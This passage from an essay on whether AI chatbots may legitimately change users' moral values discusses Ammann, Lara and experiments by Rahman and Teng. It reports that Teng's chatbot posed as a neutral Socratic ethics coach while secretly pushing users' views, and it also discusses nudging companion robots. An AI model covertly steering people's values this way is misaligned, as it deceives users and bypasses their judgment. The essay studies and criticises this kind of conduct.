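- Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. This is illegitimate.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site keeps recommending it, and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann places this case in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to change and the site was serving its owner's interests.

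Many chatbot users are in Finley's position. Rahman's participants typed whatever they liked and could have changed the subject at any time, so they had a good deal of control over the conversation, but much less over a shift in their values that they may not have noticed. *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, a reply to a critic, argues that unnoticed changes like this can alienate people from their own identity. That claim seems too strong for an effect that was gone by the next task, but it could be true of someone who talks to the same assistant every day for years.

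Ammann's second risk, which is easier to overlook, is that AI could accidentally hinder people from exploring new values. A society that stopped this exploration would take away an important freedom, even if it never imposed any values of its own. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen to argue that values guide people's attention, and that turning values into scores narrows it. Once a school measures grades, teachers may pay less attention to curiosity, which makes them less likely to notice that the grades leave something out.

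An AI system that optimises for the scores makes this worse. A human recruiter might meet an unusual applicant and realise the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. Software that ranks applicants by the firm's existing criteria would put that person near the bottom, and the firm would not discover its mistake. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based only on what its user already likes may keep him from discovering a new interest. Asking for consent before every change would not solve this problem, because nobody asks us to consent to things we never encounter.

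One reader of the series suggested that a change is illegitimate if something physically rearranges the brain, then noticed that this would rule out antidepressants. The reader next proposed that taking the drug voluntarily might be enough to make the change legitimate. But if you were paid a million dollars for each pill that made you 1% more like a mass murderer, and each pill made you a little more willing to take the next, you might agree to every step and end up as someone you would have refused to become at the start. This is a serious problem for an account based on self-direction, and for any consent process that covers only the next step. Users could reduce the danger by comparing themselves with who they were at the start as well as with who they were last month.

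Another reader argued that an illegitimate change could still be acceptable. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be unable to stop safely halfway but still want to cross. Similarly, a person might have no chance to turn back from a change, yet endorse it now and also endorse it with full knowledge. Ammann sees the appeal of this argument but doubts that we can know what a fully informed version of someone would endorse, or that there is only one such version. The legitimacy test would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, and Ammann accepts that loss in order to avoid worse outcomes. A person who knowingly steps onto the bridge seems to me to be in a different position from people whose minds somebody else changes with a button, because he has at least agreed to the crossing.

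A third reader argued that our deepest values should never change, and that people should revise only their opinions about how to serve them. But the reader admitted that people are confused about which of their values are basic and which are means. If the judge doesn't know whether strict consistency is a basic value or a means of treating people with respect, he can't use the distinction to decide what an assistant may change.

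### Asking a machine for moral help

Consent looks more promising when the user asks to be improved. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would take a user's principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend what best fits those principles. If the judge told it that he wanted to treat like cases alike, it could point out two burglars to whom he had given very different sentences. It would serve a value he already had, much as the pill for his racial aversion would.

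But an adviser like this can't be better than the principles it starts from. It could also help the colleague who thinks his aversion is justified to act on it more consistently. If it never questioned its starting principles, it might hold its user to values he would otherwise have outgrown, which is Ammann's second risk.

Lara wants a machine that improves users' thinking, and criticizes two other proposals. The first, "ethics machines", would decide for people or overrule them, so people's reasons for acting well would come from the designer. The second would nudge people towards particular attitudes. Borenstein and Arkin, for example, describe a companion robot that would use small incentives to encourage attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Users could resist, but Lara thinks the robot would bypass their judgment. AI makes such nudges more powerful because it can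 learn what works on each user and keep adjusting. Lara is more sympathetic to a robot that uses Stoic advice to stop people worrying about what they can't control, because it would help them reflect.

The Socratic assistant Lara proposes would stay neutral between moral outlooks and follow only procedural rules about good reasoning. Lara thinks that, with certain precautions, it could teach people better than a human using the same method.

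The experiments give reason to doubt that a Socratic style makes a machine neutral. Teng's team told their chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". It restated people's reasons, asked what they thought and ended each turn with a question. It must have looked much like the assistant Lara has in mind, except that it was secretly pushing people. Rahman's chatbots were a more sincere attempt at neutrality, but people's priorities still shifted in the same direction.

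A developer could check whether an assistant biases users' moral views by giving it to randomly chosen users and looking for a common shift. But a common shift wouldn't prove bias, because a good Socratic questioner should lead many people away from a prejudice that rests on bad reasoning. The developer would also need to test whether users could defend their new views against the best objections.

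Someone who signs up for such an assistant can agree to more than an ordinary chatbot user can, because he knows that it may change his moral views and wants it to help him think. He still can't know which views will change. If the judge used one, he could write down his present views first, as he could before taking the compassion pill. He could also ask the assistant to argue against whatever he had come to believe, and discuss difficult cases with a colleague who doesn't use it.
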